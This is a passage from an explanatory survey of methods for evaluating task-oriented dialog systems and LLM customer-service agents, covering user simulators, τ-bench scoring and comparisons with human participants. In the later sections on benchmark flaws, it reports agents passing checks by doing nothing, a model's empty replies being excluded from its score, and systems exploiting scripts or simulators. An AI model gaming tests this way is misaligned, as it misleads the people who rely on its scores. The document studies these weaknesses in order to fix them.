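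Williams and colleagues combined both approaches. Their network chooses which kind of reply comes next, while about 250 lines of hand-written code track the customer's details, sort restaurants by rating and block actions that make no sense, such as offering a restaurant before searching. The system got every reply right on simulated full dialogs with unfamiliar restaurants, but it completed between 1.2% and 1.9% of dialogs on the converted calls. Once a few lines of code could remove the main difficulty, a perfect score in the simulation was no longer good evidence of performance elsewhere.

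### From choosing replies to writing them

Ranking candidates is easier than writing a reply. The candidates in the restaurant tasks include every reply from the test conversations, so the correct wording is always on the list, and a system can't produce a garbled sentence. Dodge and colleagues chose ranking because it separates the content of a reply from the quality of the writing. Ranking is a reasonable way to test whether a system has the right information, but customers also need replies that are well written.

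Exact matching is harder to use when systems write their own replies. *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes per-response and per-dialog accuracy as suitable only for the simulated restaurant conversations, where the system's behaviour is very regular. For other conversations, it uses BLEU together with entity F1, which compares the names and details in a system's replies with those in the recorded ones. This brought back BLEU for systems that the fixed tasks had been meant to test without it. Adding entity F1 is still an improvement on BLEU alone, because it catches errors such as a wrong address.

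Some weaknesses persisted across several designs. On Task 3, the gated network of Liu and Perez did no better than its predecessor, getting 74.9% of replies and no complete dialogs right. *Global-to-local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019) reports that the remaining mistakes on the restaurant tasks came mainly from Task 3. The system sometimes kept offering highly rated restaurants that the customer had already turned down.

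By then, researchers had larger collections with human-written replies, such as MultiWOZ, and the simulated tasks had become too narrow and regular to reveal much about new systems.

### Fixed tests for language models

Newer tests also use checkable answers. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, give language models questions about trains, hotels, restaurants and attractions in Cambridge. Examples include the total price of a group's tickets, the distance from a hotel to a restaurant and the shortest walk between several attractions. Each problem comes in two versions, one with only the question and the data, and one with the same question and data in a conversation with a travel assistant.

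The eight models tested did consistently worse in conversation than on isolated questions. In one example, a traveller wants the last train that reaches London before sunset, and the model's instructions give sunset as 19:57. When asked the question in isolation, the model correctly chooses the 17:59 departure. In the conversation, it recommends the 19:59, which leaves after sunset. It also tells the traveller that sunset is at 9:20 p.m. and the train arrives at 9:27 p.m., so its answer is wrong even by its own figures.

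Kartáč and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the multi-turn conversation, with smaller effects from the assistant's role and the need to use search tools. A high score on isolated questions can therefore overstate how well a model will answer the same questions for a customer.

This test avoids several problems of the earlier sets. The models write freely, and another language model extracts the price, time or list of places from each reply, so the wording does not matter. The researchers checked 5,760 extractions by hand and found 95% to 99% correct, depending on the task. They adjust the final scores statistically for the remaining errors. A program can generate new examples whenever the old ones may have ended up in a model's training data.

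But the conversation before the final question is still fixed, as it was in the restaurant tasks, so per-dialog accuracy counts mistakes but doesn't measure their consequences. Some mistakes would ruin the rest of the conversation, while others would do little harm. For example, a customer who hears about the second-best restaurant first may still book a table.

A correct history can also make later replies easier. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a long series of simple additions and replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. For other models, a test that always supplies a correct history misses the later errors that their own mistakes would cause.

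Williams and colleagues ran into the limits of recorded conversations when they compared their network with two customer-support systems that their company, Microsoft, already used. They went through real transcripts and replaced the first wrong reply in each with the right one. They then discarded the rest of the conversation, because they did not know how the customer would have answered. Since this left dialogs of different lengths, they compared how far each system got before its first mistake:

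$$\Delta P = \frac{\text{dialogs where the network lasted longer} - \text{dialogs where the rules lasted longer}}{\text{all test dialogs}}.$$

The network outperformed the existing rules after training on about 30 conversations. The comparison shows which system goes longer without a mistake, but not how many customers would have recovered their passwords, because each conversation stops where the original system went wrong.

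## Conversations with simulated users, checked against real people

A simulated user, like the one Cheng and colleagues used in place of MultiWOZ's recorded tourists, responds to what the system actually says, which a transcript cannot do. The system can take any route to the goal, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of the conversation, as it could with a real customer. But a simulated user may not behave like a real customer, so Dodge and colleagues' claim that researchers can test success without human participants depends on how closely simulated conversations match those with people.

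### A customer made of rules

In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested 16 MultiWOZ systems with an older, rule-based type of simulated tourist. Each conversation starts from a goal, such as finding a Japanese restaurant in the centre and getting its address and phone number, and every system faced the same 1,000 goals. One component of the simulator converts the system's sentence into intents and values, hand-written rules determine what the tourist says next, and a third component finds a sentence that expresses it. If the system reports that nothing matches, the tourist switches to constraints that some venue in the database meets. The conversation succeeds if, within 20 turns, the system offers a venue that meets every constraint and supplies everything the tourist asked for.

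Five of the networks in the study already had scores from replayed conversations, so the two methods can be compared. Zhao and colleagues trained LaRL, the network with codes, for success.

| Network | BLEU | Success, replayed tourist (%) | Success, simulated tourist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRL | 12.8 | 79.2 | 47.7 |
| HDSA | 23.6 | 68.9 | 34.3 |
| MDRG | 18.8 | 61.0 | 19.2 |
| DAMD | 16.6 | 60.4 | 48.5 |
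| TSCP | 15.5 | 45.3 | 11.8 |

Success fell by 12 to 42 points, while Cheng and colleagues found a rise for three later networks. Replay can make a good system fail, but it also helps a weak one by replacing each of its mistakes with the clerk's correct reply. This help probably matters more for weaker systems. LaRL, HDSA and MDRG lost another advantage, because the replay gave them the tourist's wishes as input, while in the simulation other components had to work them out.

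The same experiment also tests BLEU directly. Two of the systems differed only in the last component of the pipeline, which words the reply. One used a neural network with a BLEU score of 51.6 and succeeded in 43.0% of conversations. The other picked human-written sentences from the MultiWOZ data and succeeded in 80.9%, although its BLEU score was only 33.1. Liu and colleagues had expected BLEU to work best for this component. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that leaving out details or adding unwanted ones does more damage than a low BLEU score. The simulator may also have contributed to the gap if it understood the human-written sentences more easily.

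### Two checks with people

Takanobu and colleagues then paid 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to talk to each of five systems and say whether they had achieved their goal.

| System | Success, simulated tourist (%) | Success, people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with rules and human-written sentences | 80.9 | 62 |
| DAMD | 48.5 | 23 |
| LaRL with a rule-based tracker | 47.7 | 23 |
| LaRL with a learned tracker | 40.4 | 14 |
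| Learned tracker with rules and human-written sentences | 27.8 | 27 |

The pipeline easily had the highest success rate with both the simulator and people. Across all five systems, the simulated and human success rates have a correlation of 0.84. Without the pipeline, the correlation is −0.30, and among those four systems the one that came last with the simulator came second with people. Takanobu and colleagues themselves report a separate correlation between simulated and human results for each system, ranging from 0.46 to 0.72. They conclude that simulation greatly overestimates performance but is still a valid alternative to human tests, especially early in development.

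*Results of the Multi-Domain Task-Completion Dialog Challenge* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger comparison, from a competition that was part of the eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC8). The organisers tested each entry on 500 goals with a similar rule-based simulator, then had Mechanical Turk workers hold at least 100 conversations with each system that advanced.

| Team | Simulated user (%) | People (%) | Difference |
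|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.8 | 65.8 | −23.0 |
| 2 | 88.6 | 65.1 | −23.5 |
| 3 | 82.2 | 64.1 | −18.1 |
| 4 | 80.6 | 62.9 | −17.7 |
| 5 | 79.4 | 68.3 | −11.1 |
| Organisers' baseline | 63.4 | 56.5 | −7.0 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 43.6 | −14.4 |
| 7 | 56.6 | 25.8 | −30.8 |
| 8 | 55.2 | 23.3 | −31.9 |
| 9 | 54.0 | 18.8 | −35.2 |
| 10 | 52.2 | 54.9 | +2.7 |
| 11 | 34.8 | 36.5 | +1.7 |

The simulated and human rankings of the 11 teams have a Spearman correlation of 0.74. The same five teams beat the baseline in both tests, so the simulator was good at finding the leading group but worse at ordering the teams within it. Team 5, which ranked first with people, had ranked fifth in the simulation. It had trained GPT-2, an early large language model, to handle the whole conversation, and people also rated its understanding and its replies highest. However, the human scores of the top five are close enough to be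 consistent with several different orders.

The simulator's results for the weaker teams were sometimes badly wrong. Team 9 did slightly better than Team 10 with the simulator, but people succeeded almost three times as often with Team 10's system. Teams 7, 8 and 9, whose success rates fell the most with real people, had all used reinforcement learning to train the part of the system that chooses actions. If they trained against the simulator, their systems may have learned behaviour that worked only with it. Team 10's system included LaRL, which Zhao and colleagues had trained on recorded conversations instead.

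In both comparisons, a program decided whether the simulated conversations had succeeded, while the workers judged their own. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the change of judge as well as the change of user. The DSTC8 figures also use each team's best entry in each test, and that entry may have differed between tests.

### A customer played by a language model

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a language model agent by having another language model play the customer. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the customer and GPT-5.2 as the agent.

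Before the conversation starts, GPT-4o receives an instruction to play Daiki Johnson, a customer who wants to return an air purifier that does not work well. The agent never sees this instruction. It receives the shop's policy on what agents may do for customers, and tools for reading and changing the shop's records.

The customer asks to return the purifier. The agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The customer gives the name and ZIP code but does not remember the order number, and the agent uses its tools to find the order. The customer then confirms that only the purifier is being returned and asks for the refund through PayPal.

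After the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the state the test's designers specified in advance. If the correct state shows a return of the purifier alone, with a refund to PayPal, an agent that also returns another item fails. So does an agent that says it has arranged the return but never sent the command. Reply C in the restaurant example, which confirmed a booking that did not exist, would fail in the same way. If the customer needs information, the program also searches the agent's messages for the required text. Otherwise, the wording and the order of the questions don't affect the result.

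Language models can behave differently each time they run, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts each of $M$ tasks $n$ times and succeeds $c_i$ times on task $i$, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

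The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. For example, two agents might attempt two tasks four times each. Agent A succeeds four times on one task and twice on the other, while Agent B succeeds three times on each.

| | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

For Agent A, pass^2 is the average of 1 and 1/6, because both attempts succeed in only one of the six possible pairs of attempts at the second task. The agents have the same success rate, but a company could safely give Agent A one of the two tasks, whereas Agent B is unreliable on both. A related measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits work where somebody can pick the best attempt, but not a customer's refund request, which the agent has only one attempt to handle.

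### Customers who can act

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. This is unrealistic for technical support, where the agent often has to ask the customer to do something. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a telecom setting in which the customer has a simulated phone. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer runs a command to check the phone and reports the answer.

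Barres and colleagues also automated the writing of tasks. Each fault comes with functions that create it, fix it and check that it is gone. For example, one function turns airplane mode on, another turns it off, and a third checks that the phone has service. A program combined faults to generate 2,285 tasks, and the researchers chose 114 of them. The program also checks that the listed fixes solve each task and that the problem remains until all of them are made. A telecom task succeeds if the final state passes the checks, regardless of what the agent said.

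They then measured how much difficulty the conversation adds. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher, and o4-mini's 25 points higher, when the agent could operate the phone directly and had no customer to talk to. Testing problem-solving alone would have missed these failures, as Kartáč and colleagues found for travel questions.

A simulated customer can also cause a failure. Annotators looked for mistakes by the customer, such as contradicting its own goal, in conversations where GPT-4.1 played both roles.

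| Setting | Conversations with a customer mistake | Conversations where the mistake made success impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom figures to the phone, which limits what the customer can do and report. The airline figure implies that even a perfect agent would have succeeded only about 87% of the time with this simulator. The effect on pass^k could be larger. If the simulator's mistakes occurred independently in each attempt, a perfect agent's pass^4 would be $0.87^4 \approx 0.57$, and those mistakes would make the agent look unreliable.

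Simulation makes such repeated attempts affordable. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, a conversation cost about 15 cents on average, and running every task once in each of the three settings cost about 40 dollars.

### Scores in late 2026

In 2025, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. Barres and colleagues reported a best telecom result of around 50%. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* leaderboard now lists a top score of 99.1%, which JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 share.

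Scores on the other tasks are lower. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on the English tasks in October 2026. With stricter scoring, the best results were 87.3% for airline, 88.9% for retail and 98.5% for telecom. They also built a Japanese version, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7%, 84.5% and 99.4%. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page for airline tasks, GPT-5.1 led with 80.0% on 20 November. OpenRouter, which passes requests to models hosted by many companies, uses the test to compare the hosts because it considers the test too easy to measure the models' ability.

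Some of the remaining airline failures come from the test itself. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks had no solution or had a "correct" answer that depended on luck. In one kind of faulty task, the customer has several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent has to pick one and fails if the answer key has another. To score 100%, an agent would have to guess what the key's writers intended. On the original English airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% on the 41 that needed no repair and 27.8% on the six that did.

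The first version of the airline test had more faults. According to Princeton HAL's public leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

### Credit for doing nothing

A program that checks only the final database can also pass an agent that has not helped the customer. In some airline tasks, the customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy says is non-refundable. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that stops immediately would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. These figures are the same for every $k$ in pass^k, because the agent does the same thing in every trial.

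Checking an agent's replies for required text has a similar weakness. If the text is as short as "4", an agent can pass by sending random replies or listing everything in the database. Zhao and colleagues' word-by-word network had exploited the MultiWOZ script in much the same way.

The scoring was also flawed. If an agent sent an empty reply or a garbled command, the τ-bench software treated it as a technical fault, tried again up to three times and then left the conversation out of the score. Yano and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of its 150 airline conversations with empty replies but still scored 93.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. When they counted such replies as failures, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell to 28.7%.

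Testers can fix all these faults without putting a person in every conversation. Barres and colleagues allow a task to require particular actions or statements as well as a final state, and Yano and colleagues repaired the tasks and the scoring in their version. But people had to find the faults by inspecting tasks and conversations, so an automatic test of success still needs such checking, even if only once.

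### Participants in four countries

In two studies from 2026, real people played the customer, following τ-bench's instructions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each played the customer in four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues first checked how much the choice of simulator matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer.

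| Model playing the customer | GPT-4o agent's success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 |

A gap of almost 9 points could easily exceed the difference between two competing agents. Researchers who use different simulators therefore cannot compare their scores directly, although Bordes and colleagues wanted automatic tests partly to make such comparisons possible.

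For the study with people, they chose tasks by difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks with no successes, three with one success, and so on up to five. To measure how well the simulation predicted the results with people, they calculated

$$\text{error} = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate with simulated customers at difficulty level $i$, $h_i$ is the rate with people, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks that had always failed in the simulation, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, people succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

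Chance explains some of this. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time still has a probability of $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ of failing it five times in a row, so some of the tasks at the hardest level were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a less likely explanation at the 60% level, where people did worse than their average across all levels. But each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

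The errors partly cancel out in the average. The choice of tasks fixes the simulated average at 50%, and the Americans averaged 45.2%. White participants who spoke Standard American English averaged 50.6%, almost exactly the simulated figure, while Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English averaged 39.4%. The gap widened with age, to 52.1% versus 33.4% among participants aged 55 or over. It remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

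A single simulated success rate cannot show a gap like this. The 50% figure would give a developer a good estimate for one group of customers but overestimate success for the other by more than ten points. Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the cross-country differences were not statistically significant.

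### Whose mistake was it?

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible for each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of the failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. With people, the agent was responsible for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. They attribute the customers' share to ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance with the instructions.

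Some of those failures matter for real service. When a customer gives an ambiguous answer, the agent needs to notice and ask again, and a simulator that always answers clearly never tests this. Other failures may come from the experiment. A participant with a page of instructions can forget to ask for one of the exchanges, and the database will then be wrong even if the agent did everything the participant asked. A customer who owned the items would be less likely to forget. Success rates with participants may therefore underestimate those with real customers, and many simulated rates are probably too high.

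### How closely simulators resemble people

In a larger comparison, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Together, the participants covered all 165 tasks three times. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers.

To compare behaviour, they measured features such as the share of polite messages. If a feature has the value $M$ for a simulator and $H$ for people, the similarity is

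$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, a similarity of about 48. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages and GPT-4o in 1.0%, a similarity of about 7.

Zhou and colleagues averaged such figures into four scores, for communication style, giving information, asking for clarification and reacting to errors. Their User-Sim Index, on a scale of 0 to 100, is the average of these four and two others, one for how well the simulator reproduced the agent's success rates and one for how closely its ratings of the agent matched people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when groups of human participants were compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. GPT-5 scored 72.4, about the same as the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

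In the air purifier task, the simulated Daiki Johnson explained everything in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the human participant took eight. When the agent asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent failed to find the account. The participant then gave a user ID, and later was not sure which order it was.

People also complained more. When something went wrong, simulators tended to suggest an alternative politely, while people were more likely to be blunt or call the agent useless. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. By the database check, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, while most general-purpose simulators gave higher rates, up to 77.8%. Four models trained to imitate users or people gave lower rates, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models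 were bad at following the instructions.

A developer who needs only success rates may not care whether a simulator is too polite, and some simulators matched people's success rates quite well. GPT-4o's success rates differed from people's by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. The overall index makes GPT-4o look worse for this purpose than it is, because the index includes communication style, for which GPT-4o scored only 31.5 and people scored 87.4.

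Making a simulator behave more like a person can make its success rates less accurate. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the error in its success rates rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues made a narrower change, telling simulated customers to be less polite, and this reduced the error for some of the groups that the original simulator had represented worst.

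### The database and the customer disagree

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants to say whether the agent had completed the task and to rate its efficiency, manner and overall performance. The answers were largely unrelated to the result of the database check. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their quality ratings were also nearly the same for passes and failures, much as satisfaction was in the customer-service study by Bodhwani and colleagues.

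Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what people consider success. It certainly does not measure whether a conversation was pleasant or efficient. But participants who disagreed with the check about success were not necessarily right. They could see traces of the agent's tool use but not the answer key, so some may have believed that a return had gone through correctly when it had not. In other cases the key was probably wrong, since this version of τ-bench includes the faulty airline tasks.

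Correct refusals explain another part of the disagreement. Participants could report in the survey that the agent had failed to complete the task because of company policy and had clearly explained why. Of the conversations they described this way, 81% passed the check. In those, the agent did what the shop wanted even though the customer did not get what they asked for, so a single success rate depends on whether it measures the customer's goal or the shop's.

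Simulated users are no better as judges. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher for being human-like, higher for willingness to use it again, and slightly lower for completing the task. A developer who replaces people with a simulator therefore still needs the database check, because the simulator's ratings are a poor substitute for both that check and customers' opinions.

### What to leave to simulation

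Simulation runs at any hour, gives every agent the same customers with the same goals, and costs cents per conversation. Some tests would be hard to run without it. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), AI systems build complete customer-service agents from a business's records, and the benchmark tests each finished agent with simulated users its builder has not seen.

How much a developer loses by testing only with simulated users depends on the decision. To choose between agents, a developer needs simulated customers to rank them in the same order as real customers would. Neither of the 2026 studies with people can show whether this happens, because each had its participants talk to only one agent. The best evidence is still from 2020, when rule-based simulators identified the leading group in DSTC8 but ranked some of the other teams incorrectly. Language models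 can simulate customers much more flexibly than those programs could, so their rankings may be better, but that needs testing with several agents.

There is less support for using simulated users to predict how often an agent will succeed after release. The choice of simulator alone can change the measured success rate by 9 points, and most general-purpose simulators give higher success rates than real people do. Even an accurate average can hide a group of customers whom the agent serves badly.

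Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulators to compare agents broadly, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every setting and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should then report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same with real people. Seshadri and colleagues add that developers should use several simulators and, where possible, recruit people from different backgrounds.

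The smaller set cannot be very small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.8\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent conversations with each agent. Distinguishing 70% from 60% takes about 350 for each. Distinguishing 52.1% from 33.4%, the gap between the two groups of older Americans, takes just over 100 for each group. A human check of a few hundred conversations can therefore find a group of customers whom the agent serves badly, but it will often fail to separate two good agents.
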